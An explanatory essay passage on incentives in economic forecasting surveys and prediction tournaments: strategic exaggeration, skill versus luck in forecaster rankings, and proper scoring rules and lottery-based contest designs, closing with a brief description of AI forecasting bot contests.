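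All the biased bill forecasts and most of the biased bond forecasts were too high. This is weak evidence of strategic forecasting, because interest rates fell a great deal over the period. The bill rate fell from 12.76% in June 1982 to 1.22% in December 2002. Honest economists who were repeatedly surprised by the decline would also have made forecasts that were too high. The panel's average forecast was not significantly biased for any of the three variables.

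Edward Hyman, A. Gary Shilling, James Smith and Edward Yardeni made the opposite mistake. They predicted bond yields that were too low, and they also overestimated the dollar against the yen. Smith's bond yield forecasts were 0.6 points too low on average, and Shilling, whose firm bore his name, overestimated the dollar by 13 yen. This consistency fits the Rolodex hypothesis, that reporters seek out reliable optimists and pessimists, better than the idea that forecasters were competing for first place. A sincere belief that inflation was beaten would also explain it.

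The second benchmark was a forecaster who always predicts no change. In an efficient market, nobody should do much better than this, because prices already reflect what is known. But an economist with no useful private information can do just as well by repeating the latest figure. Each error in the table is the square root of the average squared error, calculated from the squared errors that Mitchell and Pearce list.

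| | Treasury bill rate | Treasury bond yield | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists who beat the no-change forecast, out of 33 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 1.11 points | 1.05 points | 12.8 yen |
| Typical error of the no-change forecast | 1.17 points | 0.99 points | 11.6 yen |

Eight economists beat the no-change forecast for bills, but none by a statistically significant margin. About two-thirds of the economists did significantly worse than the no-change forecast for bonds, and about half did for the exchange rate. No economist predicted the direction of change significantly better than chance. The panel's average forecast for bonds got the direction right only a third of the time, significantly worse than chance.

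Mitchell and Pearce note that such large errors are consistent with an incentive to predict big changes. In the contest model's terms, the latest interest rate is roughly the common prior and private signals are poor, and contestants exaggerate most under these conditions. But economists who sincerely overestimated their ability to predict markets would do just as badly, so the difference between employers is better evidence of strategic forecasting than the whole panel's poor accuracy.

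### Permanent optimists and pessimists

Individual forecasters outside the United States also lean consistently toward optimism or pessimism. Batchelor studied forecasts that banks, companies, research institutes and other private bodies gave to the firm Consensus Economics from 1990 to 2004. The data covered the G7 countries, each with 14 to 38 regular forecasters. In every country, some forecasters were persistently more optimistic about growth than others, although the result for France was borderline. Their accuracy in predicting growth a year ahead did not differ significantly. In the United States, the optimists remained more optimistic than the others three months before the end of the year they were forecasting, when everyone had seen much of the same data.

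Batchelor argues that forecasters use optimism and pessimism as brands. A forecaster sells a number and can distinguish it from competitors' numbers only by making it higher or lower. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because growth varies so much that optimists are right in some years and pessimists in others. Batchelor also argues that the contest models of Laster and colleagues and of Ottaviani and Sørensen can't explain consistent optimism or pessimism, because they predict that a forecaster will exaggerate upward in some years and downward in others.

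The evidence doesn't show that the branding is deliberate, because economists who believe in different theories would also disagree in the same direction each year. Laster and colleagues found no type of employer that was consistently optimistic or pessimistic about American growth, apart from a few financial publications. If forecasters choose brands, firms of the same type evidently choose different ones.

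A whole panel may be too optimistic even without distorted incentives, because honest forecasters need time to tell a lasting slowdown from a few bad years. In Batchelor's data, the average growth forecast two years ahead was 1.2 percentage points too high for Italy and about 1 point too high for Germany, but almost exactly right for the United States. Long-run growth had slowed in Italy and Germany but not in the United States.

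Other employers have an interest in the direction of a forecast. According to Mitchell and Pearce, Ito found that economists at Japanese exporters predicted a weaker yen than others did, while those at importers predicted a stronger one. Each group expected the exchange rate that would help its employer. Laster and colleagues note that Ito called this wishful thinking and left open whether it was deliberate. Governments can show a similar bias. Batchelor cites a study by Ulan, Dewald and Bullard, who found that the US administration's forecasts in the 1980s were usually too optimistic about the American economy but unbiased about other countries. General optimism among government economists would have biased the forecasts for other countries too.

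Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) found that stock analysts who were more optimistic than equally accurate colleagues were more likely to move up to better jobs. An optimistic forecast helps a brokerage sell shares and stay on good terms with the company. Economists who forecast growth or inflation rarely have such a direct reason to be optimistic.

### Whether anonymity makes forecasts more honest

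The organisers of anonymous surveys hope that forecasters will be more honest if their forecasts can't win them fame or embarrass them. But anonymity removes the reputational reward for accuracy as well as the rewards for boldness and caution. Houck raises the possibility that economists may take more care over a forecast that carries their name.

If anonymous forecasts were honest, comparing their spread with that of named forecasts would help show which incentive is stronger when names are public. In the example with equal precisions, the standard deviation across forecasters is 0.5 points when they are honest, 0.25 when they shade their forecasts to protect their reputations and 0.62 when they compete for first place. A wider spread in an anonymous survey than in a named one would therefore suggest that publicity makes forecasters cautious, and a narrower spread would suggest that it makes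 them bold. The comparison could mislead if the two panels differed or if anonymous forecasters answered carelessly, which would widen their spread.

The comparison also fails if firms send the same numbers to both surveys, and Gemmi and Valchev found that many do. A firm that has already published a forecast has little reason to prepare another for an anonymous survey.

Pons-Novell's study of the anonymous Livingston Survey fits this explanation. According to Mitchell and Pearce, it found that unemployment forecasts differed by type of employer, much as growth forecasts do in *Blue Chip*. An anonymous survey offers no publicity, so its participants may have been reusing forecasts they had prepared for clients and the press. Alternatively, the differences between employers may have little to do with publicity.

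Clements makes a related point about economists who leave the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Bad forecasters may lose their jobs and leave the survey, even though it is anonymous, because they publish the same forecasts elsewhere under their own names. Economists who already plan to leave may also put less effort into their last forecasts.

A better test would compare the same economist's answers to a named survey and an anonymous one in the same month. Outsiders can't easily do this, because the Philadelphia Fed identifies its forecasters only by number. The comparison would show whether anonymity matters, but even identical answers might not be what the economist really expects.

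The reuse of published forecasts also matters for the dispute over overconfidence, because much of the evidence comes from the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters. Gemmi and Valchev's proposal that forecasters want to stand out makes sense only if the forecasters were writing for an audience that would see their names. If they prepared fresh answers for the survey, overconfidence would be a more natural explanation.

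## What a high place in a forecaster ranking shows

Coming first in a survey one year is weak evidence that an economist will forecast well the next. In the example with a common prior of 2%, suppose one honest forecaster has a signal as precise as the prior and another has a signal three times as precise. The better-informed forecaster has half the mean squared error, 0.25 against 0.5, but comes closer to the outcome in only 62% of years. Over twenty years, her average squared error would be smaller more than 90% of the time, but few economists answer a survey for that long.

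### Telling skill from luck

If forecasters' places in a ranking reflect skill, they should be similar from year to year. Stekler (1987) looked for lasting differences among 24 economists who gave monthly forecasts to *Blue Chip* between 1977 and 1982. He ranked them on each year's errors and added up each economist's ranks. The totals differed enough for him to conclude that some economists were better than others. But Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, report that in 1990 Batchelor found a mistake in Stekler's test statistic. With the correct statistic, the same data were compatible with equal ability.

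Luck can produce large differences in such totals. If 24 equally good forecasters compete in six yearly rankings, the luckiest will typically finish with an average rank of about 7 and the unluckiest with about 18, so the panel would appear to have clear leaders.

Stekler's method also needs economists who answer every survey. Christensen and colleagues (2008) used a different test that required long, unbroken records, and only three members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters qualified. The results for those three were mixed.

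D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, designed a test that allows for forecasters joining and leaving the panel. They divide each forecaster's squared error by the panel's average squared error in the same survey. A forecaster who misses growth by one point scores 0.25 if the panel's average squared error was 4, and 4 if it was 0.25. A forecaster who answered only in easy years therefore gets no advantage. Each forecaster's overall score is the average over the surveys they answered.

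To estimate what luck alone would produce, the researchers randomly reassign the actual forecasts in each survey among the people who answered it, then recalculate everyone's score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how good the score at each place in the ranking, including first, usually is when nobody has any special skill.

D'Agostino and his co-authors applied this test to the 309 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between late 1968 and 2009. Most of the actual ranking looked like the shuffled ones, except mainly for a fairly small group of very poor forecasters at the bottom. Meyler (2020) repeated the test on the European Central Bank's survey for 1999 to 2018, with 63 to 77 forecasters, and found little evidence that anyone was unusually good or bad.

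Meyler's test had limited power to find differences. Forecasts made a year ahead in successive quarters are affected by many of the same surprises, so Meyler compared only surveys that were four quarters apart. This left at most 20 forecasts per person in each comparison.

### Why some studies find lasting differences

In *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, Clements (2020) used the shuffling test on the American survey and found more evidence of skill, though often not among the very top-ranked forecasters. The table gives the scores for squared errors in forecasts about a year ahead, where 1 is average and lower is better.

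| Place in the ranking | Actual score | Usual range after shuffling | Shuffles with a better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: best forecaster | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.42 | 68% |
| Growth: a quarter of the way down | 0.64 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 2% |
| Inflation: best forecaster | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 33% |
| Inflation: a quarter of the way down | 0.51 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0% |

The best growth forecaster's score was a third of the average, where lower is better, but luck alone produced an even better top score in two-thirds of the random shuffles. The score a quarter of the way down the ranking was harder to explain by luck. So the panel contained skilled forecasters, but finishing first was poor evidence of skill, because someone in a large panel usually gets very lucky.

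Skill was easier to detect in forecasts made shortly before the outcome. Clements scored the probabilities that forecasters gave for growth one quarter ahead, with lower scores being better. The forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking scored 0.39, while randomly shuffling the forecasts among forecasters usually gave a score between 0.52 and 0.71 at that position.

Rich and Tracy studied the same European survey as Meyler and strongly rejected equal ability. They kept only people who had made at least 50 forecasts of a given variable, which left between 21 and 34. For each person they estimated

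forecaster's error = α + λ × (panel's average error),

where errors count as positive whichever way the forecast missed. If everyone were equally good, α would be 0 and λ would be 1 for all of them. The data covered growth, inflation and unemployment at two horizons, with both single-number forecasts and probabilities. Of these twelve cases, only the single-number forecasts of inflation a year ahead were compatible with equality.

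But Rich and Tracy did not find forecasters who were better in all conditions. Forecasters with a low α tended to have a high λ, so they did well in calm times and badly in volatile ones. Suppose one economist has an α of −0.2 and a λ of 1.4, and another has 0.2 and 0.6. When the panel misses by 0.25 points on average, the first economist misses by 0.15 and the second by 0.35. When the panel misses by a full point, the first misses by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. A ranking from a calm year would put the first economist ahead, even though the second would do better in a recession.

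Differences in boldness could produce this pattern even among people with equally good information. In the example with equal precisions, someone who uses the contest formula has a larger expected squared error than an honest colleague when growth is within about 1.1 points of 2%, and a smaller one when growth is further away. Rich and Tracy did not test this explanation. If it is correct, some lasting differences come from how forecasters report rather than from what they know.

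Clements's 2022 paper on forecast efficiency offers some support for that idea. Clements took the 50 most frequent participants in the American survey between 1990 and 2017, who made 55 forecasts each on average, and rejected the hypothesis that they were equally accurate. He then corrected each person's forecasts using only that person's earlier forecasts and outcomes. If someone's high forecasts had usually been too high, for example, the correction would lower the next high one. After this correction, the evidence of lasting differences in accuracy was much weaker. The less accurate forecasters had apparently made poor use of their information. Clements notes that strategic forecasting may be one reason, though overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

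The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Finding no significant differences doesn't show that all the forecasters are equally good, especially with 20 forecasts per person. An average over calm and volatile years can hide forecasters who do well in only one kind of year. And a few bad forecasters can make a panel fail a test of equality, which doesn't help a client choose among the good ones.

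### The Journal's panel on interest rates

Studies of *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel have mostly asked whether its members can predict interest rates at all. Mitchell and Pearce summarise three such studies. Kolb and Stekler (1996) examined six-month forecasts from 1982 to January 1990 and found little evidence that the economists, individually or on average, could predict whether rates would rise or fall. Greer reached a similar conclusion about the direction of one-year changes in several variables from 1984 to 1997 and in the long-term interest rate from 1984 to 1998.

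Some members will probably have good records even if nobody has any skill. If 24 economists each tossed a coin to predict the direction of rates in ten surveys, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would be right eight or more times.

Cho (1996) found a more favourable result. He studied the 24 economists who answered every survey from December 1989 to June 1994, and about 80% of them predicted the short-term rate better than a forecast of no change. Very few did so for the long-term rate or the exchange rate. Short-term rates fell for much of that period, so all the economists who expected the decline would have done well. Over the longer period that Mitchell and Pearce studied, only about a quarter beat the no-change forecast for Treasury bills. Even if Cho's economists were skilled, their success with the short-term rate would give a client little help in choosing among them,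 because about four-fifths of them shared it.

### When a forecaster calls a surprise

Economists often become famous for one correct prediction that almost nobody else made. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme outcomes are rare and signals are noisy, so a forecaster who uses all the available information well will seldom predict an extreme outcome. Someone who overreacts to signals will predict them often, and some of those predictions will come true.

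In the running example, suppose a boom means growth above 3.5%, which occurs in about 67 years out of 1,000. Three forecasters have equally precise signals. One reports honestly, one uses the formula for a large contest, and one overreacts by reporting the raw signal.

| Forecaster | Booms predicted in 1,000 years | Correct predictions of a boom | Share of predicted booms that occur | Mean squared error |
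|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 17 | 11 | 63% | 0.50 |
| Contest | 43 | 21 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Overreacting | 144 | 44 | 30% | 1.00 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts four times as many booms as the honest one, although their information is no better and their mean squared error is twice as large. Someone who remembers only the correct predictions will pick the worst of the three. A client who wants more warnings could get the same ones from an honest forecaster with the same signal by treating any forecast above 2.75% as a warning.

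Judging forecasters only in extreme years leads to the same mistake, because even honest forecasts fall short of extreme outcomes. In boom years, the honest forecaster's mean squared error is 1.23, compared with 1 for the overreacting forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this kind of evaluation, which is common in public debate, can discredit even the most skilful forecasts available. Forecasters who expect it also have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and looking at the average outcome in each group. In the table, this means counting how many of the predicted booms occurred, which favours the honest forecaster.

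Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments fit their argument. People who made wild but successful predictions in the laboratory were on average the worst predictors, according to an interview with Denrell in *Harvard Business Review*, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Denrell thought personality explained the wild predictions, which is plausible for laboratory participants, who had no clients or reporters to impress.

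Their field evidence comes from the Journal's survey of roughly 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), which quotes a *Boston Globe* article on the research. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst who predicted the most, six, also "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists, Denrell said.

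### How much the Journal evidence proves

A reviewer on the investors' website Daily Speculations objects that three years is a very short period and asks why the study didn't also use more recent data. The objection about length is sound because all the economists were predicting the same few outcomes, so one unusual rise in inflation could account for several people's successes.

The reviewer also found the definition of "extreme" strange, because the size of a 20% gap depends on the level of the variable. If economists expect a bond yield of 5%, a yield has to be one percentage point away to count as extreme. If they expect a Treasury bill rate of 1.2%, close to the actual rate at the end of 2002, a rate only 0.24 points away counts as extreme, and a single quarter-point change by the Federal Reserve could produce it. Many of the extreme outcomes may therefore have been ordinary.

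The correlation between economists' share of correctly predicted extremes and their average error was 0.53. Daily Speculations argues that some correlation was bound to appear by chance. In the example, people who often predict extremes get more of them right and usually have larger errors too. Denrell and Fang make the same point, so it doesn't refute them. But it means that the correlation mainly reflects the larger errors that come with bold forecasts, and doesn't show why some economists were bold.

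Denrell said the study used the Journal's forecasts because "those forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions", unlike television pundits, who need an audience. They may have had no incentive to be optimistic, but contest theory predicts bold forecasts, whether high or low, and the Journal publishes its forecasters' names and has often ranked them. Mitchell and Pearce found that economists whose firms carry their names make bolder interest rate forecasts, which also suggests that publicity matters. A forecaster with sound private judgement could therefore sensibly make a bold prediction in this survey to try to win.

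Strategic exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the record of the analyst with six correct predictions. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a contest with many forecasters, exaggeration can raise a forecaster's typical error by at most 41%, even when private signals are almost worthless. This analyst's average error was 2.4 times that of the others, who had the same incentive to exaggerate. If the model is roughly right, poor judgement, bad luck or an unusually strong wish for attention must also have contributed.

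Whether a correct extreme prediction is a bad sign also depends on how forecasters differ. In a panel of 70 honest forecasters, suppose ten have signals three times as precise as the common prior and the other 60 have signals only as precise as the prior. One of the ten best-informed forecasters will be closest about 22% of the time. When growth turns out to be 4%, that share rises to about 42%, because an honest forecaster needs good information to justify predicting such a high number. A correct extreme prediction is therefore good evidence of ability in this panel. It becomes a bad sign when forecasters differ mainly in how much they overreact or exaggerate.

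Sung Won Sohn's record illustrates how little one accurate forecast can show about a forecaster's skill. Sohn was the most accurate forecaster in the last period of Denrell and Fang's data, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two. He had predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. According to Denrell, Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that awards for the forecaster of the year may go to "a procession of cranks".

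Almost two decades later, Sohn was among the Journal's five top forecasters for 2024, according to the National Association of Realtors. That ranking is weak evidence of skill, because in a panel of 70 equally good forecasters, each has a 7% chance of reaching the top five in a given year and about a 52% chance of reaching it at least once in ten years.

### Why the best forecaster seldom wins

In the panel with ten well-informed forecasters, someone from the less informed majority wins nearly four times out of five. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) found a more extreme result for contests in which people estimate the probabilities of yes-or-no events. A contestant's score on each question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest total wins.

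Aldous simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants forecast 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The most accurate contestant always stated the true probability. The others were randomly too high or too low on each question, by anywhere from almost nothing for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst.

When Aldous compared contestants two at a time, the more accurate one usually won. Someone who knew the true probabilities had an 87% chance of beating someone whose estimates were off by 10 percentage points, and a 99% chance of beating someone whose estimates were off by 20. But in the full tournament of 300 contestants, the most accurate ones never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

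If every event has a 50% chance, a contestant who always says 50% scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, whatever happens. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of 1, and so has about a 14% chance of beating that by finishing below 25. If ten people guess this way, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them will beat the perfect forecaster. Their 10-point errors raise the expected score only slightly, and give each of them a chance to be lucky. The best forecasters make nearly identical predictions and get nearly identical scores, so as a group they have few chances to be very lucky.

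The result is less extreme when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous reran the simulation with errors ranging from 15 to 45 points, and the more accurate contestants became more likely to win. The very best still won less often than one might expect.

These simulations assume that one contestant's errors are unrelated to another's. Real forecasters use much of the same evidence and often make the same mistakes, so a large panel doesn't produce as many different combinations of lucky guesses. Aldous acknowledges that this is a serious limitation. He also tried a version in which half the contestants always leaned toward high probabilities and half toward low ones. One of the most accurate contestants was likely to win when about as many events happened as expected, but some of the biased contestants did better when unusually many or few happened. Batchelor's permanent optimists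 could win economic surveys in the same way in good years, and his permanent pessimists could win in bad ones.

Aldous's contestants also report their estimates without trying to win. People who care about winning may make the result even less informative. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that someone in second or third place near the end of a tournament has a reason to gamble by giving forecasts more definite than their real estimates.

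More questions help separate skill from luck. By the same paper's calculation, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions, but a 2% chance over 400. The Journal's rankings have used four or five figures a year, and those figures often move together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Eisenbeis and colleagues found that a different scoring formula can also change the order considerably.

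Tournaments on world events provide better evidence that skill can last. In a programme sponsored by the American intelligence agency IARPA, the organisers of the most successful teams grouped each year's top performers together as "superforecasters". Aldous quotes a study by Mellers and colleagues which found that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row, whereas lucky winners would be expected to fall back toward the average. Working in elite teams may have helped them, so their later accuracy doesn't measure their ability when they were chosen.

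## Contest rules and pay that reward honest reports

Forecasters in tournaments like IARPA's give the probability that something will happen. Much of the theory on rewarding honest reports is about such contests, because each event has only two outcomes and each report is a single number between 0% and 100%.

### Scores that make honesty pay

The squared-error penalty in Aldous's simulated tournament is known as the Brier score. As Aldous shows, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

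p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.22 for saying 80% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A score is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report.

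Some natural scores don't reward honest reports. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, gives an example in its *Scores FAQ* of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who reports 17% earns 0.72 on average, but one who reports 5% earns 0.80. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is a proper rule.

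Even with a proper score, forecasters may have a reason to avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) considers contests that judge people on their average Brier score. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because they can expect an honest answer to worsen their average.

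### Why a prize for the best score distorts reports

Suppose a contest awards its only prize to the forecaster with the best total Brier score. Two contestants both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If both report 70%, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 71% instead, that contestant wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Reporting 71% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

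When there are many rivals, a bigger distortion can improve a forecaster's chance of winning. For example, 100 contestants might predict ten independent events that they all think have a 90% chance of happening. If everyone is honest, each has a 1% chance of the prize. Someone who says 100% every time has a 35% chance of a perfect score, which would beat all the honest contestants. Against a single honest rival, it would be better to say 91% for one event and 90% for the rest, which wins 90% of the time.

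An honest forecaster can even be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which Alice correctly gives an event a 50% chance, while Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can win only by saying 0% or 100%.

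In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating each other. They found that these forecasters should usually exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%, much as contestants who predict numbers exaggerate away from the common prior. They also showed how someone who knows about the competition can correct the reported probabilities.

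A contestant with a large lead has the opposite incentive, which is to hedge. Suppose rivals know nothing and say 50% for each of ten events, while one forecaster correctly gives each a 90% chance. If she reports 90%, she wins outright as long as no more than two events don't happen, which has a 93% chance. If she reports 70%, she also wins when three don't happen, and her chance rises to 99%. Researchers had assumed that this incentive disappears when there are many events, but *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* proves that it doesn't. The benefit does become tiny, though. With 32 events, the forecaster in this example would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, so even a slight wish to be accurate could keep her honest.

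Some winners have described choosing their forecasts to win the contest. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who divided the probability of being right by the number of competitors with similar predictions. This is essentially the payoff in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest. The two cases show that real contestants use these strategies, but not how many do.

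Simulations suggest that distorting forecasts helps only modestly in some contests. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfectly informed forecaster faced 30 others. Honest answers put the forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two answers in the best way raised this to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting any single answer helped much less.

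### A prize decided by lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for every possible belief unless it chooses the winner partly at random. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report in a contest without randomness can have only four effects: the forecaster wins whatever happens, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Many different reports must therefore have the same effect, so an honest report can't always be strictly better than every other.

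Their solution is to hold a lottery for each event:

1. Give each forecaster a score R of 1 minus the Brier score, so that R lies between 0 and 1.
2. Set forecaster i's chance of winning that event's lottery at 1/n + (Rᵢ − R̄)/n, where n is the number of forecasters and R̄ is the average score of the others.
3. Draw one winner for each event.
4. Award the prize to the forecaster who has won the most lotteries, breaking ties at random.

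Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they can improve their chances in each lottery only by raising their own expected score. Because the score is proper, they do this best by reporting honestly. In the example with two forecasters who both believe 70%, a forecaster who says 71% has a slightly less than even chance of winning the lottery, and one who says 100% has a 45.5% chance. The idea of comparing each forecaster's score with the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it to set payments.

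Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, whatever rivals do, if forecasters think that information about one event is irrelevant to the others. If the events are also independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. For related events, they propose choosing one event at random and giving the prize to the winner of that event's lottery. That keeps forecasters honest, but with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, however many events there are.

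The lotteries add a great deal of luck. Suppose one of 100 forecasters always gives the right answer with certainty and the other 99 always give the wrong one with certainty. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has about a 1% chance. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster would win the prize less than a tenth of the time, whereas she would always win an ordinary contest.

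The method would be even harder to use in a survey like *The Wall Street Journal*'s. It also works for numbers such as inflation, if the organiser sets a range for them. But with 70 economists and five indicators, even a perfect forecaster would have less than a 14% chance of winning any of the five lotteries. Also, because growth and inflation are related, the guarantee of honesty might not hold unless the Journal chose a single indicator at random.

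### How many events a fair contest needs

Frongillo and colleagues studied how many events a contest needs to choose a good forecaster reliably. They measure accuracy by the average squared difference between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The table uses their formulas to show how many events guarantee a contest with 100 forecasters at least a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

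| Rule | Events that guarantee a good choice |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone were honest | 1,500 |
| A lottery for each event, original proof | 17.6 million |
| A lottery for each event, improved proof | 444,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 |

A real contest might need far fewer events, because these figures allow for the worst case. But the standard is also lenient, because the winner could be wrong by 30 percentage points on every event even if the best forecaster knew all the probabilities exactly. The basketball contest that Landgraf won had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, which is a lot for a contest but far below the last three figures in the table.

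The last row is Frongillo and colleagues' own proposal, which uses a standard machine learning method. It holds one lottery at the end, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(ηS),

where S is the forecaster's total score and η is a small number that the organiser chooses. In the table's example, η is 0.0025. A lead of 100 points then makes a forecaster 1.3 times as likely to win as a rival, and a lead of 1,000 points makes them 12 times as likely. One report has so little effect on these chances that exaggerating it gains almost nothing. Forecasters may still do best to distort their reports slightly, but in this example never by more than one percentage point.

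This method's advantage grows with the number of forecasters. The number of events it needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, while the number needed for separate lotteries rises slightly faster than proportionally. Both guarantees require the events to be independent. According to *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), correlated events are less of a problem if forecasters see each outcome before predicting the next, because they can update their beliefs.

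*No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends these methods to employers who must repeatedly choose which forecaster to follow. It adapts Witkowski and colleagues' lotteries so that honest reporting is the best strategy even for forecasters who plan many rounds ahead.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of lottery, which they attribute partly to the randomness. They propose comparing each forecast with a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, weighted by how well those contestants predicted the actual outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to an event whose true chance is 5%, and the event happens. An ordinary contest would penalise the forecaster heavily, but this one might compare the 6% with a combined estimate of 4%.

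In tests on real forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scoring did. It is less clear whether the method makes forecasters honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium if the contest compares forecasts with the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for a contest that has to estimate those probabilities. A forecaster who alone noticed a mistake everyone else was making might also lose points for avoiding it.

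### How contests pay in practice

Metaculus has used a compromise since March 2024. To calculate a forecaster's Peer score on a question, it takes their logarithmic score minus the average of the others' scores and multiplies the result by 100. It then adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the positive totals. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives the example of a $1,000 tournament in which three of the five forecasters have positive totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 and receive $762, $190 and $48.

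Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The reason is visible in the square. If a forecaster expects a total of T from the other questions and scores x on this one, then

(T + x)² = T² + 2Tx + x².

An honest report maximizes the expected value of 2Tx because x comes from a proper score. The last term rewards large scores in either direction, which encourages exaggeration, but its effect is small when T is large. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, everyone else reports 50%, and the forecaster expects only a small share of the prize money. The forecaster's best report is 73.5% when T is 600 and 70.3% when T is 6,000.

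The rule is less safe for a short tournament or one where many questions depend on the same event. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, announced by the blog Astral Codex Ten, divided $10,000 according to the forecasts standing on 17 January. Contestants could change their forecasts later, but this didn't affect the prizes. A single early deadline makes the contest simple to enter, but contestants can't use the outcome of one event to improve their prize forecasts of related events.

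The details of timing can also make a proper score improper. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day a question was settled. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise won't happen within the year. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

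0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9(2/52)q²,

which is lowest when q is 74%. Metaculus avoids the problem by continuing to count the days between an early outcome and the planned closing date, with a score of zero for each.

Good Judgment also recruited its superforecasters from the top 2% of the site's forecasters, so a high rank could bring prestige and career opportunities. Even a proper daily score would have left forecasters with an incentive to exaggerate to improve their rank.

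Contests can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Metaculus forecaster who commented less after realising that it was "better for me not to share". The Metaculus Cup tries to counter this by reserving part of its $5,000 prize money for the ten best comments.

### Contests for AI forecasters

AI systems now compete for larger prizes than these. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers developers $175,000 a year, mainly through $50,000 tournaments three times a year. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Having so many questions should reduce the incentive to exaggerate if most are unrelated. The rules of the *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also allow each developer only one bot that can win prizes, which stops anyone from entering several bots that bet on different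 outcomes.

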